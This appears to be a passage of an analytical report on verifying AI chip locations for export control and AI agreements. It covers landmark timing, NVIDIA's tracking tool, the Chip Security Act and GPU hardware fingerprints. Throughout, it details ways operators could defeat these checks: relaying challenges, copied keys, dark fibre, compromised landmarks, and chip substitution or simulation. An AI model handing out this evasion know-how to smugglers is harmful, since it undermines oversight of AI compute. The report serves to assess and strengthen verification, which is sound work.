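Inspectors may want equipment in the data centre for other reasons. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, discusses network taps. These intercept traffic between servers, or between accelerators and their users, and must catch all or almost all of it to be effective. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds physical monitoring and air-gapping, or cutting the data centre off from outside networks. A relay to site B needs a connection that the taps miss. Timing could reveal that connection even if nobody found the cable, and would be a small addition to a site that already had taps.

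Neither taps nor timing can expose a decoy that holds a copied key. An operator that can read a TEE's memory at site B could copy only the connection's key to site A, between the attestation and the timed phase. The device can give the operator less time to copy the key by starting the timed phase immediately after the attestation.

The timings show only that the chip is near the device, so the inspector also has to stay with the device or fix it to the building in a way that would reveal tampering. If the inspector leaves it plugged into server 17 unattended, the operator can move the server and the device together to site B, and the replies will arrive as quickly as before once both are running again.

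## Timing the reply across the internet to locate a chip

An operator who moves server 17 by lorry can take an inspector's device along with it, but not a landmark in somebody else's building 20 km away. The timing is less precise with a landmark because the challenge and reply travel farther and cross a public network instead of a USB cable, so it can place a chip in a region but not in a particular hall. That may be enough for an export rule, which mainly has to keep chips out of certain countries.

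Brass and Aarne described a scheme for locating a chip by timing its reply in 2024, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They chose timing because the more familiar methods are easy to fool. Researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, and real GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre anyway. A machine's internet address and the wifi networks or phone masts around it can also indicate roughly where it is, but one researcher faked those for less than $120.

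### From a signed reply to a circle on the map

A later plan from IAPS fills in the details. Together, the two documents describe roughly this procedure:

1. A registry records each chip's public key, owner and declared location.
2. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark near its declared location, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks in range.
3. Each landmark sends a fresh challenge and starts its clock. The chip signs the challenge, and the landmark checks the signature and notes the round-trip time.
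4. Each landmark repeats this about 20 times and uses the shortest time to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The verifier draws these distances as circles around the landmarks. The chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

Most GPUs can't carry out this exchange alone, so the server's main processor handles the connection. Under the plan, the processor may only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to use the GPU's key. Otherwise the operator could leave the processors at site A and move the GPUs to site B, and the landmark would time the processors instead of the GPUs.

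Keeping only the shortest time helps an honest operator, because other traffic sometimes delays its replies. It doesn't help a cheat, because no reply from a distant chip can travel faster than light.

The overlap can be much smaller than any of the circles. Suppose timing puts a chip within 150 km of each of two landmarks that are 160 km apart. Each circle is 300 km across, but their overlap is only 140 km wide and about 250 km long. A third landmark off to one side would usually shrink it further.

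For export control, the verifier only has to check that that area contains no forbidden territory, without pinpointing the chip within it. IAPS treats this as a separate problem, easier than locating a chip that could be anywhere.

### Which speed to assume

The verifier converts time into distance as it does at close range, but over the internet it must choose a speed for the signal. Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in ordinary glass fibre, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the reply therefore came from at most about 100 km away at the fibre speed, or 150 km at the vacuum speed.

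It is safer to calculate the distance limit from the speed of light in a vacuum than from the slower speed in fibre. Suppose the operator moves a chip to site B, 300 km from the landmark, and carries the challenge and reply over a direct radio link. Radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so the reply could arrive about 2 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, not counting the time for signing. A verifier who assumed fibre would conclude that the chip was at most 200 km away and wrongly rule out site B, whereas the vacuum speed gives a limit of 300 km, which leaves site B as a possibility.

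An honest chip at site A has to reply within those 2 milliseconds. Travelling 20 km each way through straight fibre takes 0.2 milliseconds. Network equipment, indirect routes and variation in the chip's signing time use up some of the remaining 1.8 milliseconds.

The signing times of Chakraborty and colleagues' phones varied too much to tell one phone from another nearby, but that variation would fit easily into the 1.8 milliseconds here and add only about 50 km to the distance limit. The signing times of Parno's TPMs would still vary too much. At this range, the signature can stay inside the timed phase if the chip's signing time is consistent enough.

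### Indirect routes

Real networks are usually a bigger problem than the chip. Internet traffic follows commercial agreements and available cables rather than the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. Delay also doesn't always increase with distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

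Detours on the internet only add delay, so they can't make a distant chip pass, but they can cause a chip to fail even when it is where its operator says it is. After some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne expected that a verifier who assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to confirm a truthfully reported location, perhaps in more than half of all cases.

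In their case study, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km. The measurement couldn't rule out China, and someone would have to investigate.

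With the vacuum speed, however, the honest chip's limit grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the Osaka landmark could no longer rule out that the Tokyo chip is in Shanghai. Adding a landmark in Tokyo would solve this. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to the places where companies install chips, especially near the borders of restricted countries.

The later plan calibrates for slow networks. The landmarks time messages to each other over known distances and use the results to draw a curve that gives a distance for each delay, with about 95% of the pairs lying within it. The resulting limits are tighter than those set by the speed of light, but they are based on ordinary networks, not physics. An operator with an unusually fast line can therefore keep a chip farther away than the curve indicates.

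### Slowing replies down and speeding them up

An operator can easily delay a reply, which makes the circle larger. A chip at site B could therefore reply so slowly that the verifier can't rule out site A. But a delay can't make the chip seem nearer than it is, so the circle still contains its true position. A verifier can defeat the tactic by treating a slow reply as a failure to prove the declared location. The operator then has to reply quickly enough, and an honest one can reduce the delay, for example by paying for a more direct connection.

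Added delay is more dangerous if the verifier uses the timings to estimate a most likely position. An operator can push the estimate in a chosen direction by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. If the verifier uses the timings only to set upper limits on distance, selective delays only enlarge some of the circles.

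Making replies faster takes more effort. The usual way is to lease dark fibre, cable that a telecoms company has laid but isn't using. It avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne consider a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner claims it is in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away. They estimate that a private line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a state or a large smuggling business could afford.

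Dark fibre would defeat a calibrated limit in the two-site example too. Suppose calibration with the landmarks shows that a round trip of 3 milliseconds normally means a distance of at most 200 km. A round trip over a straight private fibre from site B, 300 km away, also takes 3 milliseconds, so the verifier would wrongly place a chip there within 200 km. Under the vacuum rule the same reply gives a limit of 450 km, which includes the chip's true distance. The vacuum rule thus protects against fast lines, but with it the verifier can clear fewer honest chips.

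An attacker could also take over the landmarks and report false times. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Adding landmarks helps defend against this, and the later plan uses a method that tolerates a certain share of landmarks reporting false times.

This is harder to arrange for an agreement between states than for export control. The landmark used to show that the chip is at site A rather than site B has to be near site A, so it is probably in the country the verifier suspects. Distant landmarks in friendly countries can't replace it, because their circles would be too large to exclude site B. If the host government could tamper with the nearest landmark or secretly move it, the verifier would lose the only measurement that can exclude site B.

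### What the check catches with two sites

Timing the reply locates whatever holds the key, and the results for the four ways of cheating follow from that. The times below assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and they exclude signing time.

| What the operator does | Where the answering key is | Earliest possible reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered chip at A answers for a machine at B | Site A | 0.13 milliseconds | Passes |
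| It moves a registered chip to B and forwards challenges from A | Site B | 2 milliseconds | Fails if the cut-off is below 2 milliseconds |
| It copies a registered chip's key, leaves the copy at A and uses the chip at B | Site A | 0.13 milliseconds | Passes |
| It runs unregistered chips at B | No registered key is involved | No reply | Nobody tests them |

The check works well for the moved chip. The forwarding computer at site A receives the challenge but can't sign it, so it has to wait for the chip at site B to do so. Sending the reply straight from site B to the landmark would be slightly quicker than sending it back through site A, but would still take 2 milliseconds.

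Someone who has copied a chip's key can still pass the check by replying from any computer close enough to the landmark, even one outside the building where the chip is supposed to be. One computer could hold the keys of many chips. One proposed remedy is to combine the timing with a physical fingerprint of the chip.

When a registered chip at site A answers for other hardware, the timing is correct, but the verifier misunderstands what it proves. Similarly, if a Chinese company rents remote access to accelerators in Malaysia, every chip is at its registered location. IAPS puts such cases outside the scope of its plan.

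### Prototypes and NVIDIA's own software

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100. Such a demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can run these checks without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence of how many chips would wrongly fail on busy servers in distant countries, or of how well the system would resist an operator with its own fibre.

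NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server-reported data and communication delays to judge whether they are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free. NVIDIA gave no start date when it made the tool compulsory for specialised cloud companies outside the US, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out.

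NVIDIA can also put commercial pressure on customers to cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region have to join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. But a smuggler who buys servers through a front company and never connects them to NVIDIA has no partner status to lose. The system covers 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter as many as the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 and 2025, and those GPUs presumably belong to the owners with the least to hide.

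A regulator could rely less on the data a server reports about itself than on measured delays. The cloud company controls the server and may be able to falsify its data, whereas a delay measured by a trusted landmark, with a reply signed by the GPU, is much harder to fake. For now the tool is probably best at detecting when chips stop reporting or suddenly take longer to reply, which gives investigators a reason to visit.

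### Costs and accuracy

Brass and Aarne estimated that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and another $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain. At those rates, 50 landmarks would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years. The figures, which they called extremely tentative, exclude the work of investigating suspicious results.

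The number of landmarks needed depends on the accuracy the verifier wants. The later IAPS plan cites an experiment in Europe that used 80 landmarks and had a median error below 100 km, and one in the United States that needed 450 for similar precision. At Brass and Aarne's prices, 450 landmarks would cost between $0.9 million and $2.9 million a year, which is still cheap compared with the chips. Half of the estimates had errors larger than the median, and the estimate for an honest company's chip near a border may be one of them. The plan therefore recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days before anyone accuses a chip's owner.

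The most thorough independent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026. It compares the available methods by four criteria:

- verifiability
- accuracy
- security
- repeatability

By these criteria, physical inspection and timing by landmarks did better than the other methods, which included inventory software and inspection by video or mail. Timing is cheaper than inspection and scales better to large numbers of chips. The recommended design is a central timing system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

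CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It also finds significant shortcomings that would limit what the checks achieve, and thinks these have received too little attention in the debate. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That would be enough to distinguish site A from site B, but not site A from a second data centre in the next town.

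Another weakness is that chips change hands. If each owner is responsible for reporting its own chips, a dishonest owner can stop reporting. CSET therefore wants a single organisation to know where each chip should be, however often it is resold. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also recommends that an independent company certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. NVIDIA has such a conflict because it would be using its own software to check its own customers.

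Brass and Aarne, writing for IAPS, had been similarly modest about what timing can do against a determined state. They conceded that even the best methods wouldn't locate chips reliably in every case, and compared their scheme to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The comparison fits export control, where each intercepted shipment is a gain, better than it fits an agreement on AI development, where a single undetected large training run could be the violation the agreement was meant to prevent.

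### What the critics say

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America. NVIDIA has also said that its GPUs can already collect the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

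NVIDIA now uses delays to check locations in its own product, so it is hard to argue that the method is infeasible. It is still fair to call such checks untested against a deceptive operator.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that features for checking a chip's location could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chip, including those of American allies. This concern has some basis, because data centres normally block messages from unknown outside computers, and the IAPS plan requires owners to change their firewall settings so that landmarks can reach the chips. A regulator could limit the danger by letting the chip answer only signed requests from listed landmarks, but the program that handles those requests could still have bugs.

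The critics also fear that a location check will grow into a "kill switch" for turning chips off remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A company could still add one voluntarily. The fear has some basis, since both IAPS documents suggest that chips might one day slow down or stop working if their location can't be confirmed. The later plan would allow this only after thorough testing.

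The campaign group proposes on-site audits for data centres without an internet connection. An AI agreement that followed MIRI's proposal to cut declared data centres off from outside networks would also prevent the verifier from timing replies across the internet. The verifier would then need a landmark on the premises, or a single guarded line to one nearby.

China's government objects to the bill for other reasons. When senators moved in July to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing called the American restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

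One common objection, that chips are not known to be diverted, has become weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged in Senate testimony on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

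### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill has become more flexible and slower since its introduction. The May 2025 text, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every chip the bill covers. By July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed timing through a trusted landmark as one option, alongside on-site audits and certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips.

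The committee version of March 2026 keeps the choice of mechanisms and extends the deadline to one year. Rehman criticises the delay and the wording on audits, which must be "periodic" but need not be unannounced. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things out of the building beforehand. Landmarks have an advantage over such audits because they can time a chip at any hour without warning.

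In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Act. The Act still needed approval from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the sponsors needed, since both chambers' leaders had already agreed to include the bills.

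As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text but was expected to within days. It has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. If it becomes law this month with the one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require some mechanism on exported chips. Unless the final text removes the choice, the department could choose audits or inventories instead of landmarks.

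## Recognising a chip by its manufacturing differences

A copied key at site A can pass a landmark's timing check while the chip works at site B, so Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by manufacturing differences in its silicon instead of by its key.

### Physically unclonable functions

Two chips of the same design always differ slightly in their wires and transistors, so a signal takes a little longer to cross one than the other. A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses such differences to answer inputs called challenges. In one common type, the arbiter PUF, the challenge selects two paths that have the same design, a signal starts down both, and a small circuit records which copy arrives first. The answers to many challenges form a pattern that even the manufacturer can't reproduce on purpose. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*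 (Sfyrakis and Groß, 2020) lists PUFs among the hardware that designers can use in remote attestation.

Nobody can add such a circuit to chips already sold. A software fingerprint avoids the problem by running an ordinary program and recording how the chip's parts behave. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a usable hardware fingerprint has to differ enough between devices to identify one, and stay stable over time and under outside disturbances. Achieving both is hard because a measurement sensitive enough to pick up manufacturing differences will also pick up temperature and background activity.

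Data-centre GPUs of the same model differ measurably. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran the same matrix multiplication on most of the GPUs in five American computing centres and found that speeds varied by about 8% among GPUs of the same model in the same centre. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that four NVIDIA A100s in a single server took different times to change their clock frequency. But one speed measurement wouldn't identify a chip among thousands, because many chips are equally fast. A fingerprint needs many separate measurements from different parts of the chip.

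### DrawnApart

Researchers first recognised GPUs by their manufacturing differences to show a privacy risk. A website that can recognise a visitor's GPU can track that visitor without cookies. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) uses a script that makes the browser draw a set of points repeatedly. Each time, the script gives a different part of the GPU a slow calculation and records how long the drawing takes. The list of times is the GPU's fingerprint.

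In the laboratory, a classifier picked the right computer out of ten with identical NVIDIA GPUs 95.8% of the time. With 23 identical Intel machines, it was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. To check that the fingerprint came from the chip, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two computers, which did not change the fingerprints. When they swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, the fingerprints moved with them.

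Later versions made the GPU's threads, which are small tasks that run side by side, compete with each other instead of timing them. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren had the threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and recorded the order in which they got it. On six identical computers, this was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and up to 1.5 times as accurate. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used a shared counter instead of a lock and could identify a device among 500 with 70% accuracy.

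### A race with a new course each time

Tee and Happel adapted the counter race to AI chips. A GPU consists of many streaming multiprocessors, which are processor units that work in parallel. The NVIDIA H200 has 132. The race goes like this:

1. The verifier sends a seed, a number from which the program generates a sequence of random-looking choices.
2. In each round, the seed determines which thread in each processor unit takes part and how long it waits before it starts.
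3. Each thread reads the shared counter and adds one to it. The first to arrive reads the lowest number, the next reads one more, and so on.
4. After many rounds, the program joins all the numbers into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

The order of arrival depends on the seed and on small differences in how quickly each unit can reach the counter. The verifier compares two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. Suppose a chip's record for some seed begins 0, 2, 1, 3. An answer beginning 0, 1, 2, 3 differs from it by 2 over these entries, while one beginning 3, 1, 0, 2 differs by 6 and more likely comes from another chip.

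The seed works like a nonce, so an operator can't reuse a saved fingerprint. But although the verifier can check a signature on a new nonce, it can't calculate the correct fingerprint for a new seed. It has to run each seed on each chip beforehand, keep the list of results secret, and use each seed only once. Tee and Happel would run the seeds before the chips are sold.

The experiment used 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace and ran two seeds ten times on each, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A test run counted as correct if the closest record came from the same chip.

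| Test | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. Most of the errors with one run presumably come from occasional runs that differed a lot from the same chip's others, which would explain why a second attempt helps. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. The identification accuracy is impressive for a method with no machine learning, but the confidence intervals reflect the number of runs more than the number of chips, and all the runs came from the same 24 chips.

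Keeping enough seeds is practical. A daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds. Recording them at eight runs each would take nearly 12 hours per chip, so a fleet of 10,000 chips would lose about half a day of its work.

### A map of delays inside the chip

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure delays directly. Their certificate is meant to help customers check whether a rented GPU that can't sign reports is the one they paid for. A program makes one processor unit at a time fetch data from different regions of memory and counts the clock cycles each fetch takes. Units closer to a region get their data sooner, so the results form a map of the chip's internal distances. The certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of the measurements, and anybody can check it without a GPU.

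The map is very stable. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the typical unit's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025%. The map can also be used to tell what kind of chip it is. An H200 has two halves with 66 units each, while the newer B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and fetching data from the other piece takes 30 cycles longer.

The main result for identity is that a classifier assigned every processor unit to the right chip, but the two chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this can't show that the method separates chips of the same model.

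A companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), compared two L40s, which are data-centre GPUs. Their average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the delays of corresponding units typically differed by about 12 cycles, and a classifier always told the two chips apart.

Two chips are a very small sample, and part of the difference between them may not come from random variation. The L40's design has 144 processor units, and NVIDIA switches off two of them. Alpay and Başaran think the choice of units probably contributes to the pattern. There are at most 10,296 ways to choose two units out of 144, so if this choice were the whole explanation, well over half of the chips in a fleet of 10,000 would share a map with another chip in the fleet.

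#### The B200 and the 11 decoy sites

The certificate also covers location. Alpay and Alpay used 169 volunteer-hosted devices around the world to time connections to a server with a B200. They discarded one device because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites (other places the server might have been).

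The accuracy came from having a device nearby. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km at the speed of light in fibre, or 118 km in a vacuum. In another test, the best limit for a server in Sofia was 3,168 km, and the method ruled out only nine of 11 decoy sites and couldn't exclude Reykjavik.

The GPU took no part in the timing. The measuring devices connected to an open network port, and any computer at that address could have replied. An operator could leave a computer at site A to reply, run the delay program on the GPU at site B and put both results in one certificate. The hashes would show that nobody had altered the results since, but not that they came from the same site.

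### Forwarding the challenge to the real chip

Hardware fingerprints are plausibly robust against cloning, but a stand-in doesn't need to reproduce the enrolled chip's fingerprint if it can forward the challenge to that chip, just as it would forward a request for a signature. Alpay and Alpay recognise that network timing is vulnerable to relays, but write that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a stand-in can't reproduce the enrolled chip's map. *CPU-Auth* likewise rates hardware fingerprints as far more robust than software ones against both relaying and cloning.

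The certificate is even easier to cheat because it doesn't involve a fresh challenge. A host could record the map once and submit it again later with a little noise added. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts, which excludes the operator of sites A and B.

Tee and Happel rely on the response time to expose a relay, and they point out that an inconsistent run time would hide one. They give no figure for how much the run time varies. If it varied by 1%, the verifier would have to accept replies up to 29 milliseconds later than the fastest possible one, which is long enough for light to travel through 2,900 km of fibre and back.

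Sinha and colleagues measured how much the run time of a matrix multiplication varies when the same GPU repeats it. The typical figure depended strongly on the computing centre. Applied to a run of 2.9 seconds, it would give these margins:

| Variation | Slack | Distance through fibre | Distance at the vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (Summit) | 3.5 milliseconds | 350 km | 520 km |
| 0.44% (Longhorn) | 12.8 milliseconds | 1,280 km | 1,910 km |
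| 1% (assumed) | 29 milliseconds | 2,900 km | 4,350 km |
| 6.06% (Corona) | 176 milliseconds | 17,600 km | Anywhere on Earth |

Site B is 300 km away, so a relay adds at least 2 milliseconds. To detect that delay, the verifier would need a run time that varied by less than 0.07%, and even Summit's GPUs weren't that consistent. A race for a counter uses less power than a large matrix multiplication, so its run time may well be steadier, but somebody would have to measure it to confirm this.

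The operator can also create slack by making the program faster. If run time is inversely proportional to the chip's clock speed, overclocking by 1% gains another 29 milliseconds. The verifier should also record each chip's own run time at enrolment, because a single cut-off for the whole model would have to allow for the 8% difference between chips, or about 230 milliseconds.

An operator can therefore leave a copied key at site A to sign the landmark's challenges on time, and forward the fingerprint challenges to the chip at site B. Both checks succeed, even though Tee and Happel introduced the fingerprint to catch copied keys. The fingerprint would catch them only if its timing were nearly as tight as the signature's.

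One remedy is to shorten the race. Laor and colleagues tried an early version that took 150 milliseconds and identified ten older Intel chips with 98% accuracy. A variation of 1% would then be 1.5 milliseconds, which is less than the 2 milliseconds or more that a relay to site B adds. Another remedy is to divide the 2.9 seconds into 100 short races and send each seed only after the previous answer has arrived. A relay to site B would then add at least 200 milliseconds in total, much more than the 29 milliseconds of slack. Neither remedy has been tried on AI chips, and short races might give noisier fingerprints.

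### Ageing, temperature and scale

An AI chip may be in use for years, but the longest of the 2026 stability tests lasted six hours. Tee and Happel say they have not yet tested the effects of transport, restarts, temperature or age.

The older results give some reason for concern. DrawnApart's accuracy fell to 50.3% when Laor and colleagues tested computers after a restart. Some computers kept the same fingerprint, while others' fingerprints changed a lot after every restart. A new version of the browser reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 60%. Tee and Happel's program doesn't run in a browser, but a driver update could have a similar effect.

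Laor and colleagues saw no effect of temperature, but they tested only between 26.4 and 37 °C. GPU temperatures differed by 30 °C or more in the air-cooled centres that Sinha and colleagues studied. The L40's map of average delays hardly changed overall during an hour at full load, but its finer details changed. A classifier that Alpay and Başaran had trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual processor units was right only 8.5% of the time under load. When trained under load, it was right 91.4% of the time, so a verifier may need separate records for different conditions.

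Unstable fingerprints weaken the check even if nobody cheats. If 1% of genuine chips fail the check each day, a verifier monitoring 10,000 chips gets 100 false alarms a day. It can accept looser matches, which makes substitution easier, or record the fingerprints again, which gives the operator a chance to present a different chip.

Fingerprints are also harder to rely on when an operator has many chips. Tee and Happel asked which of 24 chips had produced a fingerprint. A regulator already knows which chip should be answering and has to decide whether the match is close enough, so it needs to know how often a wrong chip would pass. Suppose that a random H200 had a one-in-10,000 chance of resembling a given chip closely enough to pass. A chip swapped by accident would rarely pass, but an operator that could search through 10,000 spare chips would have a 63% chance of finding one that did.

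### Simulating a chip

Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) are called "unclonable" because it is hard to make a second chip with the same manufacturing differences. An operator may not need a second chip if a program can predict the original's answers. Researchers have broken simple arbiter PUFs by training a program on recorded challenges and answers. An operator is even better placed to do this, because it owns the chip and can run as many seeds as it likes before moving it.

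The L40 measurements suggest that the differences might be fairly simple to describe. Alpay and Başaran measured 36,352 delays, one for each combination of 142 processor units and 256 places in the cache, a fast memory on the chip. They then approximated each delay as

delay = average + a(unit) + b(place)

Here a is a correction for the processor unit and b a correction for the place in the cache. These 399 numbers accounted for 87% of the variation, and adding one more term raised that to 98%. If the order of arrival in a race depends mostly on such delays, a program given them might simulate the race well enough to pass, possibly in less than 2.9 seconds. But the race also depends on how the chip schedules its threads, which NVIDIA doesn't publish, and small errors could build up from round to round. Tee and Happel don't claim to have ruled out a simulation, and expect that doing so would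 take several cycles of attack and repair.

They also suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, so that an operator who can simulate the known ones can't be sure of simulating the next. This would help against simulation if the verifier has run the secret programs on every chip before sale. It wouldn't help against a relay, because the chip at site B can run a new program as easily as an old one.

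*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles made of timed calculations, which are meant to show that a GPU is doing a certain amount of work. The correct answer is the same on every chip, so the verifier needs no enrolment and can invent new puzzles at any time, but a correct answer doesn't identify the chip.

### What a convincing experiment would look like

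All the accuracy figures so far come from chips whose owners weren't trying to deceive anybody. To find out whether a fingerprint resists an adversary, researchers would have to give an attacking team the program's source code, full control of the servers and several weeks with a few hundred enrolled chips of one model. The team would then face new seeds under a time limit in three trials:

- **Substitution:** the team has to answer for an enrolled chip with the most similar other chip it can find.
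- **Simulation:** the organisers take the enrolled chip away, and the team has to answer with a program.
- **Relay:** the team keeps the chip, but behind a connection whose delay the organisers increase step by step.

The relay trial would measure the greatest distance from which a chip can still pass, which is the number a regulator needs most. For substitution and simulation, about 3,000 attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeds, at least with that team's methods.

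The organisers would have to decide in advance how closely a chip must match and how quickly it must respond. They would also have to apply the same limits to honest chips after a year of ordinary use, including restarts, driver updates and a move to another building. Otherwise they could make any attack fail by choosing limits so strict that many honest chips would fail too.

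## Inspecting a chip and recording which key it holds

A verifier can check a signature or a hardware fingerprint only against an earlier record, such as the register of public keys for site A. An examiner creating that register can read a module's serial number and see a public key appear on a screen, but must still determine whether the key came from that module.

If an inspector records a key under the wrong chip, later signatures can't reveal the mistake. Suppose an operator shows the inspector a dead accelerator while a working one elsewhere responds to the inspector's challenges. The register will then list the working accelerator's genuine key under the dead one, and every later report signed with that key will match the register.

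### Parno's remedies

Parno proposed two replacements for the rule that a computer's own report settles which TPM is inside it:

- HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c): TPM t is inside computer c if a secure hardware connection leads from c to t.
- TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c): TPM t is inside computer c if a trusted person p says so.

He then went through the practical ways of doing either.

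| Remedy | What the user has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new port wired only to the TPM | The wiring | Manufacturers would have to agree on it and build it |
| An existing port, such as USB | The software between the port and the TPM | Malware can change that software |
| A button that starts a trusted program | The wiring and the program | Malware can answer if the user connects the verifier before pressing the button |
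| A barcode or printed hash of the key on the case | The maker and the label | Somebody can cover or replace the label |
| Start-up firmware that displays the key | The firmware | The user can't tell whether the firmware is trustworthy |
| A third party's certificate | The third party | The third party has to identify the TPM first |

Parno considered the new port the most secure remedy, because it leaves the user almost no chance to make a mistake and doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. He doubted manufacturers would add it. Among the remedies that looked feasible, he preferred a printed string of letters and digits, which the user could type into a simple device.

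Most of these remedies fail if the suspect is the machine's owner, who can rewire a port, install other firmware or print a new label. The alleged smugglers, for example, copied serial-number stickers onto replicas. Ding and Tsudik, in *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation*, also consider printed keys unsuitable for resold devices, because the previous owner may have tampered with them.

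The third party's certificate is a better remedy for a regulator, who gains a lot by moving the problem of identifying the TPM to an inspector. The inspector can open the server and connect equipment that a remote verifier never could. Parno objected that the certificate only moves the problem, since the third party needs one of the other remedies to identify the TPM. That is a fair objection in the case of Alice at her computer.

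### Which chip is answering?

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call the inspector's difficulty the root-of-trust identification problem. The root of trust is the component on which all other trust in a machine depends, here the chip that holds the key. The verifier picks a physical device A, receives a public key, and has to decide whether the chip inside A issued it. A good protocol has two properties:

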